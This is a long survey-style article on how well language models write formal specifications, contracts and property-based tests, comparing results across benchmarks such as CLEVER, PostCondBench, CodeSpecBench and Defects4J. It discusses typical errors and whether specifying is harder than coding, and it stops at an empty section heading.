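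Harder problems lowered the scores, from 90% to 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 73% to 27% for GPT-5.3 Codex between the easiest and hardest ratings, although few problems are in the hardest band. It is more surprising that Gemini 3.1 Pro still failed on one in ten of the easiest. Agarwal and colleagues' case studies suggest why. The mistakes are often omissions of something that the description states outright:

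- One problem gives a set of rectangles, promises that all of them except at most one share a common point, and asks for such a point. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.3 Codex both checked the coordinates of each rectangle and left out the promise. The resulting contract demands an answer even where none exists, so no program can meet it.
- The problem about sticks asks for the rectangle with the smallest ratio of squared perimeter to area. GPT-5.3 Codex required a possible rectangle and forgot that it had to be the best one.
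- On a third problem Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote an elaborate formula about unions of intervals, which rejected right answers. Opus 4.6 described the same output column by column, more simply, and passed.

More cases of the same kind would hardly change the scores. When Agarwal and colleagues recalculated them for smaller test sets, the scores fell steeply over the first few cases and had nearly levelled off by 25 to 50 cases per group. Adding more such cases also wouldn't detect an error that no competitor thought to exploit.

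### Whether specifying is harder than coding

Agarwal and colleagues argue that models often fail to specify problems that they can solve. GPT-5.3 Codex's specification failed on 245 problems. Tests can grade a program reliably only if each input has a single right output, which is true of 197 of these problems. The researchers had results for the model's own Python programs on 187 of those 197, and the model had solved 153 (82%).

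For most of these failed specifications, then, the model could solve the underlying problem. The figure does not show that specifying is harder than coding, because the sample contains only failed specifications. If a model succeeded at each task 80% of the time, independently of the other, it would write correct code for 80% of the problems it failed to specify. It would also write correct specifications for 80% of the problems it failed to code.

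A fair comparison of coding and specifying needs both success rates on the same unselected problems, and other numbers in the study nearly provide this. Of the 581 problems, 489 have a single right output for each input, and GPT-5.3 Codex specified 292 of these (60%) correctly. It also solved at least 153 of the other 197 in Python. Its success rate would therefore be lower for coding than for specifying only if it solved fewer than 139, or less than half, of the 292 problems it specified correctly. That is very unlikely, because it solved 82% of the problems where its specification failed, and those are presumably harder.

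GPT-5.3 Codex almost certainly succeeded more often at writing programs than at writing specifications, but the tasks also differ in other ways. The specification has to recognise invalid inputs, which a Codeforces program never has to do. The programs were also in Python, which models are far better at than Verus.

Verina, a Lean benchmark from Ye and colleagues, uses the same language for code and specifications and does not select its problems by outcome. On its 189 tasks, OpenAI's o3, the best of ten general models in 2025, wrote correct code 72.6% of the time and a correct and complete specification 52.3% of the time, with one attempt at each. The models did worse on postconditions than on preconditions. To score a specification, the evaluator tries to prove that it agrees with the reference. If the proof attempt is inconclusive, the evaluator uses test cases, typically 5 that the specification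 should accept and 12 that it should reject. These test cases check a specification much less thoroughly than the hacks do, so 52.3% may be too high.

When o3 had to write both a solution and a specification for the same task, it got both right 41.2% of the time. If the two outcomes were independent, its separate success rates would give 38%. The two abilities thus seem only loosely connected, in which case a model will have solved most of the problems it failed to specify.

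Ye and colleagues also gave the models the reference program. This barely improved the specifications and sometimes made them worse, while a reference specification reliably improved the code. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked newer models, including GPT-5.5, to write contracts that a verifier could check for 500 contest problems with solutions in C. When the program was correct, giving the models the description as well as the program did not increase the share of contracts that verified. This is weak evidence about the value of a description, because a contract can verify and still be too permissive. When the program was wrong, some contracts verified anyway, either because they were too weak to expose the bug or because they repeated it.

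### Full contracts in Python

If part of the difficulty lies in languages like Verus, models should do better when they write contracts as ordinary Python functions. Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard*, tested 24 models this way on 40 tasks adapted from HumanEval. They changed either the wording of each task or the task itself so that a memorised answer would not help. All 40 tasks have a postcondition and 19 also have a precondition. The model saw the description and a few examples but no program, and had to state the condition in English before coding it. The researchers sent each request ten times.

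Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, did best, with an average accept@1 of 0.78 across preconditions and postconditions. The best open models, Gemma 3 and Athene, reached 0.47. These rates are for single conditions, so a task that needs both to be right would have a lower rate. As in *Verus-SpecGym*, the weakest models failed mostly because they didn't follow the required form. They returned an explanation instead of the requested code, or wrote a function that did not return true or false.

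Incorrect answers from the stronger models were often nearly right. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 both passed 93% of the tests on the one task that no model solved. That task asks for the string with the longest "stutter", which the description defines as a run of the same letter, but both models also counted repeated digits. Another task replaces runs of spaces with a dash. Some of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers to it failed only one test, because they treated the input, a vertical tab, as a space. Prasetya and colleagues concede that the description was arguably ambiguous on this point.

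An automatic test generator produced the vertical tab. The hand-written tests already exercised every branch of the reference programs, but 9.6% of the Claude 3.7 Sonnet postconditions that passed them failed once generated tests were added. Conditions that needed an explicit loop or recursion were the hardest for nearly all the models. Nested statements such as "every x in a is greater than every y in b" were much easier.

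### Proof as the standard

A proof that a specification is equivalent to a correct reference rules out errors that tests can miss. *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) requires such a proof for 161 HumanEval exercises in Lean. The model writes a specification from the description, without seeing the reference, and must then prove that the two are equivalent. The references are deliberately written so that they don't reveal the computation. For example, the reference for adding x and y requires that the result minus x minus y is zero, so a model that writes "the result is x + y" must prove that the two conditions are equivalent.

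Between 71% and 87% of the specifications compiled, depending on the model and method, but no combination produced more than 3 proofs of equivalence in 161 exercises. We can infer very little about the specifications from the low number of proofs, because a missing proof can mean that the specification is wrong or that the model could not find the proof within the ten minutes it had.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, tried to make the proofs easier. They used the proof assistant Rocq and replaced the equivalence proof with a separate small proof for each test case. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest at 28.0%, followed by GPT-5 at 15.2% and Claude 4.5 Opus at 14.6%. Between 22% and 40% of these three models' specifications did not compile.

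But the low scores are largely due to missing proofs. Each exercise has 756 test cases on average, and a specification fails if even one proof is missing. When Yang and colleagues tested their own expert-written specifications the same way, with Gemini 3 Pro as the prover, only 30.5% passed. Gemini 3 Pro's specifications did almost as well as the experts'. The fallback in *Verus-SpecGym* avoids this problem because it can run a specification on a test case when the proof fails.

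Better provers have since made the CLEVER scores more informative. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, ran three agents on the benchmark and found that 80 of its 161 reference specifications were faulty. They sent each finding to Thakur and colleagues, who accepted all 80. Of these faults, 48 were slips in Lean, such as writing "P and Q" for "if P then Q". The other 32 were errors of meaning, most often a misreading of the description (21 cases). These faults show that human experts are not a very high standard on this task, since people wrote the references, spending an average of 25 minutes on each, and colleagues then reviewed them.

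These are the results of the agents' first attempts, with a simple prompt:

| Model | Proved equivalent, all 161 exercises | Proved equivalent, 80 with a sound reference | Judged a valid reading, 80 with a sound reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59 | 58 (72.5%) | 70 (87.5%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 49 | 48 (60.0%) | 65 (81.3%) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 34 | 33 (41.3%) | 52 (65.0%) |

The proved figures are a lower estimate of accuracy. Some descriptions allow more than one reading, often because they leave the behavior on unusual inputs unspecified, and a specification based on a different reading from the reference can never be equivalent to it. Sosso and colleagues counted 13 exercises where this ambiguity kept every specification from matching a sound reference. The figures for valid readings are closer to an upper estimate, because they rely on the agents' own verdicts about the specifications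 they had written. Sosso and colleagues inspected Claude's verdicts and found them well reasoned.

Opus 4.6's true rate on these exercises is therefore probably between 73% and 88%, compared with 51% in *Verus-SpecGym*. Some of the difference must be because the Lean exercises are older, shorter and better known. But every specification that Opus 4.6 submitted in Lean compiled, which supports the suspicion that its Verus score understates how well it can turn a description into a contract.

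## Specifying methods inside real software projects

In the contest problems and exercises covered so far, the description states nearly everything that matters, and the program only turns an input into an output. A method in a larger project often changes the object it belongs to, calls code in other files, and has a comment that leaves much of its behaviour unstated. Two benchmarks from 2026 test models on such code. PostCondBench, by Zhang and Zhai, consists of methods that already work, while half of CodeSpecBench, by Chen and colleagues, consists of bug reports and feature requests.

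### Postconditions for 420 working methods

Zhang and Zhai selected 210 Python and 210 Java methods from 121 open-source projects. The methods average 30 lines, and the projects' own tests run almost all of those lines. Each method has about 24 mutants. Standard edits, such as changing one operator, produced some of them, and GPT-4o mini produced the others by rewriting a single condition, loop header or method call. Every mutant fails at least one of the project's tests.

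The model writes a set of conditions, using JML for Java and the contract library icontract for Python. A set that is test-correct on the project's own tests counts as complete only if it also rejects every mutant. This is a stricter standard than an average bug-completeness score.

Every method in the benchmark has a complete set of postconditions. GPT-5 mini, which was given the mutants, wrote 276 of these sets, and two experts produced the other 144 by refining its drafts. The experts dropped another 111 methods because a complete set was impractical. Some of these methods return a sequence that a program can read only once, so checking it would use it up. Others only print messages, which a postcondition cannot check. The scores therefore cover only methods for which a complete set could be written.

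With one attempt per method, GPT-5 wrote a test-correct set 48% of the time and a complete set 26% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote test-correct sets more often (63%) but complete sets less often (21%). Both models date from 2025, and the figures are averages over both languages and three kinds of input. The best open model, Llama 4 Maverick, wrote a test-correct set 21% of the time and a complete set 9% of the time. Extra attempts helped GPT-5 more than Claude. With five attempts per method, GPT-5 wrote at least one complete set for 45% of methods, and Claude did so for 29%.

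Both models would have scored higher on completeness if the benchmark had used only standard edits as mutants. Without the mutants from GPT-4o mini, Claude's score would have been 29% instead of 21%, and GPT-5's 31% instead of 26%. Removing the standard edits raised the scores by only about 2 points.

### Input, length and dependencies

The model received the method's comment, its code, or both. When it received only the comment, it still saw the rest of the file, but without the method bodies.

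| Input | GPT-5, test-correct | GPT-5, complete | Claude Sonnet 4.5, test-correct | Claude Sonnet 4.5, complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment only | 43.4% | 17.7% | 59.3% | 15.0% |
| Code only | 49.3% | 29.0% | 64.5% | 23.4% |
| Both | 52.0% | 29.8% | 65.0% | 23.7% |

Showing the model the code raised completeness by more than half, and adding the comment to the code raised it by less than one further point. On the EvalPlus exercises, which have fuller descriptions, the code had brought no significant benefit. All the code was correct in both tests, so the scores with the comment alone are the better guide for someone who suspects a bug.

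Completeness fell sharply as methods got longer. When Claude saw only the code, its sets were complete for 39% of methods under 20 lines, 21% of those with 20 to 39 lines, and 8% of longer ones. A longer method usually has more branches and effects to describe, and omitting one of them is enough to leave a mutant undetected.

Methods that need other code from the project, or an outside library, were also harder than methods that run with the language's standard library alone. These are the scores with both comment and code:

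| Methods | GPT-5, test-correct | GPT-5, complete | Claude Sonnet 4.5, test-correct | Claude Sonnet 4.5, complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java, standalone | 76.8% | 57.8% | 80.5% | 45.9% |
| Java, dependent | 66.2% | 39.3% | 77.5% | 33.5% |
| Python, standalone | 41.9% | 24.5% | 60.3% | 22.3% |
| Python, dependent | 33.5% | 13.9% | 48.4% | 7.2% |

Claude's correctness on Java hardly changed when methods had dependencies, but its completeness fell by 12 points. It could still write true statements about these methods, though fewer of them determined the result. Some of the difference may come from length, which the comparison does not hold constant.

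Dependencies also complicate repair with a verifier. A caller's proof can fail because the contract of the function it calls is too weak. A tool that repairs only the contract at the point of failure then keeps changing the wrong one. *SpecAgent* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that can go back and strengthen the called function's contract. When the agent used DeepSeek V4 on 50 C programs from 14 projects, 97% of the conditions it wrote were correct, and they covered 89% of the conditions in the reference specifications.

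These figures are much higher than those on PostCondBench, but they are for single conditions. If a function needs five conditions and each has an independent 89% chance of being covered, all five are covered only 56% of the time. The agent also had a verifier to check its work, and inferred its contracts from the code. *Fun2spec Code Contract Synthesis At Scale* (2026), which describes a tool for industrial C++ code, reports a similar gap between correctness and strength. The tool's accuracy was 85%, and it produced the strongest possible contract 60% of the time.

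### Why the postconditions failed

Zhang and Zhai examined 50 incorrect sets of specifications from GPT-5 and Claude. In 54% of them, the model misused the specification language or its library. In another 34%, the specifications required behaviour that neither the code nor the comment supported. The rest had mismatched brackets or failed on a null value.

More than half of the Java mistakes in the largest group involved `\old()`, which refers to the value an expression had before the method ran. A postcondition needs it whenever a method changes existing data. Suppose a method doubles every price in a map called `prices`, which links product names to prices. A model might write:

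```
//@ ensures prices.entrySet().stream().allMatch(entry ->
//@   entry.getValue() == 2 * \old(prices.get(entry.getKey())));
```

A person would read this as meaning that each new price is twice the old price of the same product, but a tool can't check it at run time. The tool has to compute the expression inside `\old()` and save the value before the method starts. At that point it has no product to look up, because `entry` is a temporary variable that exists only when the postcondition goes through the map after the method has finished.

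Writing `\old(prices).get(entry.getKey())` does not solve the problem. It saves a reference to the map, and the method then changes the contents of that same map, so the postcondition would compare each new price with twice itself. The model has to save a copy:

```
//@ ensures prices.entrySet().stream().allMatch(entry ->
//@   entry.getValue() == 2 * \old(new HashMap<>(prices)).get(entry.getKey()));
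```

The condition is now correct but still incomplete. A faulty method that empties the map satisfies it, because no entries remain to violate it.

The unsupported requirements are harder to spot because they look reasonable. One Python method cleans up a text key and, according to its comment, removes repeated and trailing underscores. Claude's postcondition also forbids leading underscores. The comment on a Java method that reads a number from a given count of bits reads "doesn't handle signed values". Claude interpreted this to mean that the result is never negative, but the method can return negative numbers because it doesn't treat the sign bit specially.

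Zhang and Zhai reduced misuse of the notation by adding a short guide to the prompt, with a summary of the official documentation and a few examples. With both comment and code as input, GPT-5's correctness rose from 52% to 77% and its completeness from 30% to 40%. Claude's correctness rose from 65% to 81% and its completeness from 24% to 28%. Zhang and Zhai report larger gains for Claude because they compare its guided scores with its averages over all three kinds of input, 63% and 21%.

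The guide turned sets that had failed because of minor technical errors into valid ones, but it did not make correct sets more likely to be complete. The share of correct sets that were complete was 57% before the guide and 52% after it for GPT-5, and about 36% and 35% for Claude.

Zhang and Zhai looked at 50 cases in which a test-correct set had let a mutant through. In 78% of them the set constrained the return value too loosely, and in 16% it ignored a change to an object. In 34% of all cases, the loosely constrained return value was just a single number, text or truth value. For example, one Python function computes the distance between two vectors. Claude required the result to be a decimal number that is at least zero, and zero exactly when the vectors are equal. A mutant that starts its running sum at 1 instead of 0 gives the wrong distance between any two different vectors, but it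 passes because the result is still positive. GPT-5 caught the mutant by computing the distance again, which amounts to writing the function a second time.

### Problems and project issues in CodeSpecBench

Chen and colleagues tested preconditions as well as postconditions, in two settings. For the first, their benchmark, CodeSpecBench, has 2,494 self-contained problems from LeetCode, a programming practice website. LeetCode's judge determined which inputs are valid and which outputs are right. To pass, a specification must correctly classify all the test cases for its problem, about 218 per problem.

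The second half uses the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of bug reports and feature requests from 12 Python projects. For each issue, the model receives the report, the files that the official fix changed, and the names of the functions to specify. It writes code that wraps those functions and checks every call to them. The specification is correct if it reports no violations while the tests run on the repaired project. It is complete if it reports a violation when the tests that expose the bug run on the unrepaired version.

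| Model | Problems: correct | Problems: complete | Problems: both | Issues: correct | Issues: complete | Issues: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 82.0% | 59.7% | 47.0% | 19.6% | 45.8% | 9.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1% | 52.8% | 46.2% | 30.8% | 53.0% | 18.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.0% | 46.0% | 40.5% | 37.4% | 57.2% | 20.2% |
| GPT-5 | 75.1% | 52.4% | 40.2% | 18.8% | 58.6% | 8.6% |
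| DeepSeek V3.2 (open) | 72.9% | 34.7% | 24.3% | 20.2% | 30.2% | 6.8% |

On the problems, every model in the table wrote correct specifications more often than complete ones, so the faulty specifications were mostly too permissive. On the issues, the models wrote complete specifications more often than correct ones, and Chen and colleagues conclude that models write overly restrictive specifications for code in a project.

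Part of the explanation is that the two halves set different tasks. A LeetCode description covers the whole problem, so a model can easily write a postcondition that accepts correct solutions. Rejecting incorrect ones is harder because models wrote them as serious attempts. An issue describes a single fault. A postcondition that checks for that fault will reject the unrepaired code, but any general claim about the function's behaviour may fail where other parts of the project call it in ways the issue doesn't mention.

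A specification can count as complete here even if it constrains the code on only one input, as in an example from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. According to the issue, SymPy raises an error on the equation n·cos(n) − 3·sin(n) = 0 when it should return a symbolic description of the solutions. The model's postcondition requires that description only when the equation is exactly this one, so a patch that handled no other equation would satisfy it.

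Some specifications really were too strict. One lists the types a function may return but leaves out ordinary decimal numbers, which are also valid. Another assumes that the length of a data table is always defined, which is untrue of sparse matrices, a compact format for tables that are mostly zeros. Errors of this kind, together with assertions about a function's internal details, made up 35% of Claude's failures on the issues. Another 33% came from specifications that used names without importing or defining them. A missing import makes valid tests fail, so it lowers the correctness score without showing that the model misunderstood the behaviour.

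The uneven number of tests also exaggerates the reversal. Each issue has about 120 tests of behaviour that should stay the same, but only about 3 that expose the bug. If a specification classified each test correctly with an independent probability of 99%, it would get all 123 right on the repaired project 29% of the time, and all 3 right on the unrepaired one 97% of the time. Real tests are not independent, but the imbalance still makes a perfect result harder to get on the repaired project. When Chen and colleagues scored the share of tests instead, Claude's specifications accepted 68% of the right behaviour and rejected 58% of the wrong behaviour. Gemini 2.5 Pro's two rates also switched order, while GPT-5's specifications still looked too strict, accepting 52% of the right behaviour and rejecting 59% of the wrong behaviour.

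### Is specifying harder than solving?

Chen and colleagues argue that writing a specification is much harder for models than writing a solution. Their main evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4.5 specified 21.0% of the issues correctly but solved 77.2%. GPT-5 specified 10.2% correctly and solved 72.8%. The 21.0% figure differs slightly from the one in their main results.

This gap does not measure difficulty alone, because the two sets of scores were obtained under different conditions. The solution scores come from the companies' own reports, where a model normally works as an agent that can run commands and tests. For the specifications, models had a single attempt and could not run anything. The benchmark also added tests that the companies' scores do not reflect.

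Both a solution and a specification must pass every test, but this is easier for a solution. The existing code already passes the 120 or so regression tests, so a small patch only has to avoid breaking it. A specification is written from scratch, and one wrong assertion about an unusual call makes it fail.

The comparison is fairer on the LeetCode problems. Qwen3-32B, an open model run without extended reasoning, solved 71.2% of them and correctly specified 13.1%. But as on Codeforces, only the specification has to handle invalid inputs. Wrong type and range constraints accounted for 48% of GPT-5 mini's failed test cases and 54% of those for GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's open model. In one typical case, the specification set the upper limit too low and rejected a valid number. Such errors matter in a contract, but they are weak evidence of whether the model understood the algorithm.

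Newer models also write correct code more often than correct specifications. On the programming-competition problems in *VeriContest* (2026), GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 97.5% and a correct specification for 57.2%. GPT-5.4 mini wrote correct code for 83.9% and a correct specification for 7.9%. The benchmark requires a precondition to be equivalent to the reference and the model to write the proof, so some of the specification failures may be missing proofs. The results of Agarwal and colleagues imply a gap in the same direction for GPT-5.3 Codex.

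In real projects, the gap between solving issues and specifying them depends heavily on how strictly the solutions are judged. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on the same 500 issues. The model's patches passed the hidden tests on 85.0% of them. Only 58.2% of the issues had a patch that also passed an audit, in which models searched for inputs where the patch behaved differently from the official fix. In a separate experiment, Opus 4.8 wrote formal specifications with a verifier's help, and auditors accepted 46.0% to 61.4% of them, depending on the verification language. Under comparable scrutiny, specifying and solving were about equally hard. The two audits applied different criteria, so the comparison is rough, but it gives little support to a gap of 56 points.

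The errors in *SWE-Proof* also differ from those in CodeSpecBench. Few of the specifications had a precondition that was too strict, and 11% to 16% rejected intended behaviour. The most common fault, in 37% to 52% of cases, was that the specification covered only some of the functions involved in the issue. CodeSpecBench could hardly have revealed this fault, because the model is told which functions to specify.

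### What an imperfect specification is worth

A specification can be useful even when it fails a strict benchmark. Chen and colleagues had a model write ten solutions to each LeetCode problem, then a specification and five test inputs. They discarded inputs that the precondition rejected, ran the solutions on the rest, and ranked the solutions by how often the postcondition accepted their output. With Qwen3-8B, the top-ranked solution was correct 62.2% of the time, compared with 59.4% for a randomly chosen one. With Qwen3-32B, the figures were 73.9% and 71.2%.

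Qwen3-8B's specifications helped even though only about one in twenty was fully right. Ranking works as long as a specification rejects wrong solutions more often than right ones. But the gain was small compared with what was possible. Five solutions picked at random included a right one on 73.3% of the problems, so a perfect ranking would have scored at least that much. The experiment also has no comparison with simpler methods, such as choosing the output that most solutions agree on.

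Ma, Mikek and colleagues found no such gain on project issues. When Opus 4.8 wrote its own specification and verified an implementation against it before submitting a patch, it resolved 83.8% to 85.6% of the issues, about the same as without a specification. Of its specifications for unresolved issues, 92% failed the audit, compared with 51% of those for resolved issues.

When the benchmark supplied a correct specification, the resolution rate rose to between 94.0% and 96.2%. Some of that gain came from learning which functions to change, since that information alone raised the rate to 88.2%. The system that produced the specifications had also seen the official fix and the hidden tests, which no model sees in ordinary use, so the specifications could settle questions that the issue left open. A version in structured English did at least as well on the hidden tests, at 97.8%, so the gain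 seems to come from stating the intent more clearly, not from the formal notation.

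## Catching real bugs with generated specifications

Mutants only approximate the mistakes that programmers make, so several studies have tested generated specifications on real bugs. When a project's history contains both the buggy and the repaired version of a method, a postcondition counts as catching the bug if it holds in every test of the repaired code and fails in at least one test of the buggy code. Requiring it to hold on the repaired code excludes assertions that fail on everything. A postcondition can catch a bug this way only if some test triggers the bug.

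### Historical bugs in Java projects

Endres and colleagues followed their EvalPlus experiment with one on Defects4J, a collection of 835 bugs that developers found and fixed in 17 Java projects. Each bug comes with the buggy and fixed code, the project's regression tests and at least one test that reproduces the bug. The researchers used the 525 bugs that run under Java 8, whose fixes changed 840 methods. GPT-4 and StarChat each wrote ten postconditions per method from its comments and the surrounding class, then ten more when also given the method's buggy code. The researchers always asked for a postcondition covering one aspect of the method's behaviour, and collected 33,600 in total.

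| Model | Input | Compiled | Held on the repaired code | Bugs caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | comments | 65% | 32% | 35 |
| GPT-4 | comments and buggy code | 73% | 39% | 47 |
| StarChat | comments | 25% | 11% | 19 |
| StarChat | comments and buggy code | 29% | 12% | 24 |

Together the four settings caught 64 bugs (12.2%) using 40 attempts per method, and the best single setting caught 47 (9.0%). Both models did better when they saw the buggy code, so the extra information about names and types helped more than any tendency to copy the bug into the postcondition hurt.

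One of the bugs that GPT-4 caught was in Apache Commons CLI, a library for command-line programs. A method wraps text to a given width and indents every line after the first. Its comment describes the `width` parameter as "The number of characters to display per line", but the buggy version left the indentation out of its calculation. With a width of 40 and an indentation of 4, later lines could be 44 characters long. From the comments alone, GPT-4 wrote:

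```
assert rVal.toString().lines().allMatch(line -> line.length() <= width);
```

This specification fails on the first line that is too long, which directly identifies the cause. It is far from complete, since a method that returned an empty text would pass, but it does check the rule that the bug broke.

None of the postconditions caught a bug in Apache Commons Compress, a library for archive files. The faulty method treated some files smaller than 512 bytes as tar archives, and the fix makes it throw an exception instead. The postconditions in this experiment apply only when a method returns normally, and the model was not prompted to specify when a method must throw an exception. A postcondition could still have caught the bug by requiring every accepted file to be an archive, but checking that would need a second format detector.

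The count of 64 also depends on the reproducing tests, which exist only because developers had already found the bugs.

### What a failed assertion is worth

In GPT-4's best setting, 73 of every 100 postconditions compiled. Of those, 39 (53%) held in every test of the repaired code, so they were correct as far as the tests could show. The other 34 rejected correct behaviour.

A programmer who sees an assertion fail also needs to know how likely the failure is to mean a bug. The published figures for the best setting suggest that roughly 2% to 20% of failing assertions pointed to the real bug. That setting produced 8,400 postconditions, of which about 2,860 compiled but failed on the repaired code. Nearly all of these would presumably fail on the buggy code too, because the two versions differ only by the fix. The setting caught 47 bugs, so at least 47 postconditions caught one. At most 700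 did, because all the settings together caught bugs in only 70 methods, and this setting produced ten postconditions for each.

Even this range is optimistic for everyday use, because every method in the experiment had been part of a bug fix. Most methods in a project contain no known bug, so a larger share of the alarms would be false. Without the repaired code, the programmer has to decide whether the assertion follows from the documentation, which is easy for the line width but much harder for a condition on an internal data structure.

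One remedy is to run new assertions on the project's existing tests and discard any that fail. This should remove many wrong assertions with little effort. It also removes any correct assertion that fails because the existing tests trigger a bug nobody has noticed.

### Comparison with TOGA and Daikon

Endres and colleagues compared their results with those of two older tools. *TOGA* (2021) introduced a neural network that works with EvoSuite, a generator that produces sequences of Java calls. For each sequence, TOGA predicts either that the code should throw an exception or that a particular assertion should hold. TOGA caught 57 bugs in Defects4J, 42 of which were among the 525 that Endres and colleagues used. TOGA and the language models caught 101 different bugs between them, but both caught only 5 of these.

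Much of this difference comes from the tests. The postconditions were checked with the developers' tests, which reproduce the bugs, while TOGA relied on tests generated by EvoSuite. For 52 of the 64 bugs that the postconditions caught, EvoSuite produced no test that reached the faulty code, so TOGA could not catch them. The totals of 64 and 42 therefore do not show which method is better. Most of the bugs that only TOGA caught involved a missing or unexpected exception. TOGA caught the archive bug with a test that passes the method 179 bytes and expects an exception.

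Some of TOGA's successes needed little insight. *Neural-Based Test Oracle Generation* (2023), a replication of the experiment, includes a bug that counted as detected because TOGA predicted no exception, which is the default assumption in any test.

Daikon, the other tool, observes a program's runs and reports relations between variables that held during them. Endres and colleagues ran it on the buggy versions for the same 101 bugs, using the regression tests but not the tests that reproduce the bugs. It produced postconditions for 78 of the bugs. Only three caught a bug, and two of those were wrong in general.

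One of the two involves a method in a mathematics library that returns a starting value for a search. The correct value is d/(d − 2) when the parameter d is greater than 2, and 1 otherwise. The buggy version used the formula for every d, so it returned −1 for d = 1. Daikon inferred its postcondition from tests in which the method returned about 1.00002 and 1.5, and the postcondition allowed only those two values. It therefore excludes −1, but also 3, the correct result for d = 3. GPT-4's postcondition required only that the result is not negative, which catches the bug and is true of the correct result for every d.

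Daikon infers rules from observed runs, with no information about what the code is meant to do. If a bug affects those runs, its effects become part of the inferred rule. Otherwise, Daikon can catch the bug only if the pattern in those runs happens to exclude the faulty result.

### Invariants for whole classes

A method can return the right result and still leave its object in a damaged state that causes a failure later. A class invariant, a condition that must hold before and after every call to a public method, can catch this damage. *ClassInvGen* (Sun, Agashe and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write invariants for C++ classes, along with sequences of method calls, without expected results, to test them on. If an invariant fails to compile or is violated during the calls, GPT-4o can try up to three times to repair it before the tool discards it.

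Without this filter, 77% of the invariants for nine standard data structures passed a separate set of unit tests, and all of them passed with it. The invariants also caught 118 of the 1,057 mutants (11%) that the unit tests had missed. One such mutant set a hash table's load factor, which controls how full the table may become, to −0.75 instead of 0.75. No tested result changed, but the mutant violated an invariant requiring the load factor to be positive.

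The team then generated 56 invariants for a class of more than 1,600 lines in Z3, a widely used logic solver. One of Z3's main authors reviewed them. Leaving out repetitions, there were 34:

- 11 were correct and useful, including 2 that the developers had already written
- 5 were correct but of limited use
- 16 were correct but useless, such as checks that the compiler already makes
- 2 were wrong

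An error rate of 2 in 34 is far better than the rate on Defects4J, but the filter achieves it by treating the code as correct. Sun and colleagues had corrected a few bugs in the data structures before the experiment. If they had left one in and the generated calls had triggered it, a correct invariant would have failed, and the tool would have rewritten or discarded that invariant. The results therefore support using ClassInvGen to protect working code against later mistakes, but provide little evidence about whether it can find existing bugs.

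### Agents that look for broken properties

To find existing bugs, a tool needs a rule that isn't derived from the code's behaviour, and inputs that break it. Property-based testing provides the inputs. The tester writes a property, which works like a postcondition, and a random input generator, which takes the place of a precondition. A library such as Python's Hypothesis then runs the program on many inputs and reduces any failure to a small example. If the generator produces inputs that the program need not handle, it causes the same kind of false alarm that Richter and Wehrheim traced to missing preconditions.

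Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, built an agent that works on its own to read a Python module's code, documentation and callers, write properties that the code appears intended to satisfy, test them, and examine each failure before reporting it. Using Claude Opus 4.1, it produced 984 bug reports on 933 modules from 100 packages.

Two of the researchers reviewed 50 reports, drawn at random from the 80% that the model had scored highest. They judged 56% to be valid bugs (95% confidence interval 42% to 70%) and 32% to be worth reporting to the maintainers. Of the 21 reports with the highest score on a later scale, 18 were valid. The reviewers' first verdicts agreed only slightly better than chance (κ = 0.31), so it was often hard to say what counted as a bug, even when looking at the code. Each report cost $5.56 to produce, or about $10 per valid bug and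 $17 per bug worth reporting. The real costs are probably somewhat higher, because the sample left out the lowest-scoring reports.

One valid report concerned a NumPy function that draws random numbers from the Wald distribution. Such numbers are never negative, but rounding errors sometimes made the function return negative ones. The agent found the bug by testing a correct property, but its proposed fix was wrong, according to *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing* by Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues. The researchers wrote their own fix, which NumPy's maintainers accepted.

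*A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, October 2026) tried the same agent with the newer Claude Opus 5 on ten large programs, including the database PostgreSQL and the compiler GCC. The agent's tests produced 627 distinct failures. The researchers first examined 30 of them and found that 9 were real bugs (30%, with a confidence interval of 17% to 48%). Maaz and colleagues had counted reports that the agent had already checked and a model had ranked, so the lower rate here doesn't mean that the newer model did worse.

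For a longer bug hunt, Naziri and colleagues added two filters. A model discarded likely false alarms, and the researchers read and reproduced each remaining bug before reporting it. They submitted 180 reports. Maintainers had confirmed 109, rejected 3, and not yet answered 68. Other people had independently reported 44 of the confirmed bugs, leaving 65 new ones. The low rejection rate applies to the whole process, including the human work, not to the properties as the model first wrote them.

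Of the 180 reported bugs, 156 were wrong results rather than crashes or hangs, so a tool that only looks for crashes would have missed them. One test exposed a fault in cronie, a program that runs jobs at set times. According to the manual, `*/2` in the day-of-week field means every second day starting from Sunday, but for a period beginning on a Sunday, the program also listed a run at midnight on Monday. The agent found this by writing a 92-line Python model of the manual's rules and comparing the model's schedule with cronie's. A second version of the program was useful here because it was based on the documentation.

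None of these figures shows how many bugs the agents missed. *PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this by planting 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries. Each bug breaks a documented rule, but the library's own tests don't catch it. When asked for property-based tests, the models found between 42% (Grok 4.1 Fast) and 83% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) of the bugs. Claude Opus 4.8 found 81%. *Spec-Driven PBT* (Shukla, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reached 88% on the same bugs with Opus 5. Models probably find a smaller share of real bugs, because the benchmark includes only bugs that a property-based test can expose.

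The wording of the prompt made a large difference. When it asked only for a test that fails, Opus 4.8 found 39% of the bugs, because it usually stopped after finding one. Jing and colleagues examined some of the bugs that the property-based tests missed, and 62% of these were missed because the generator left out the inputs that trigger them. The equivalent error in a contract is a precondition that is too strict.

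### Code written by models

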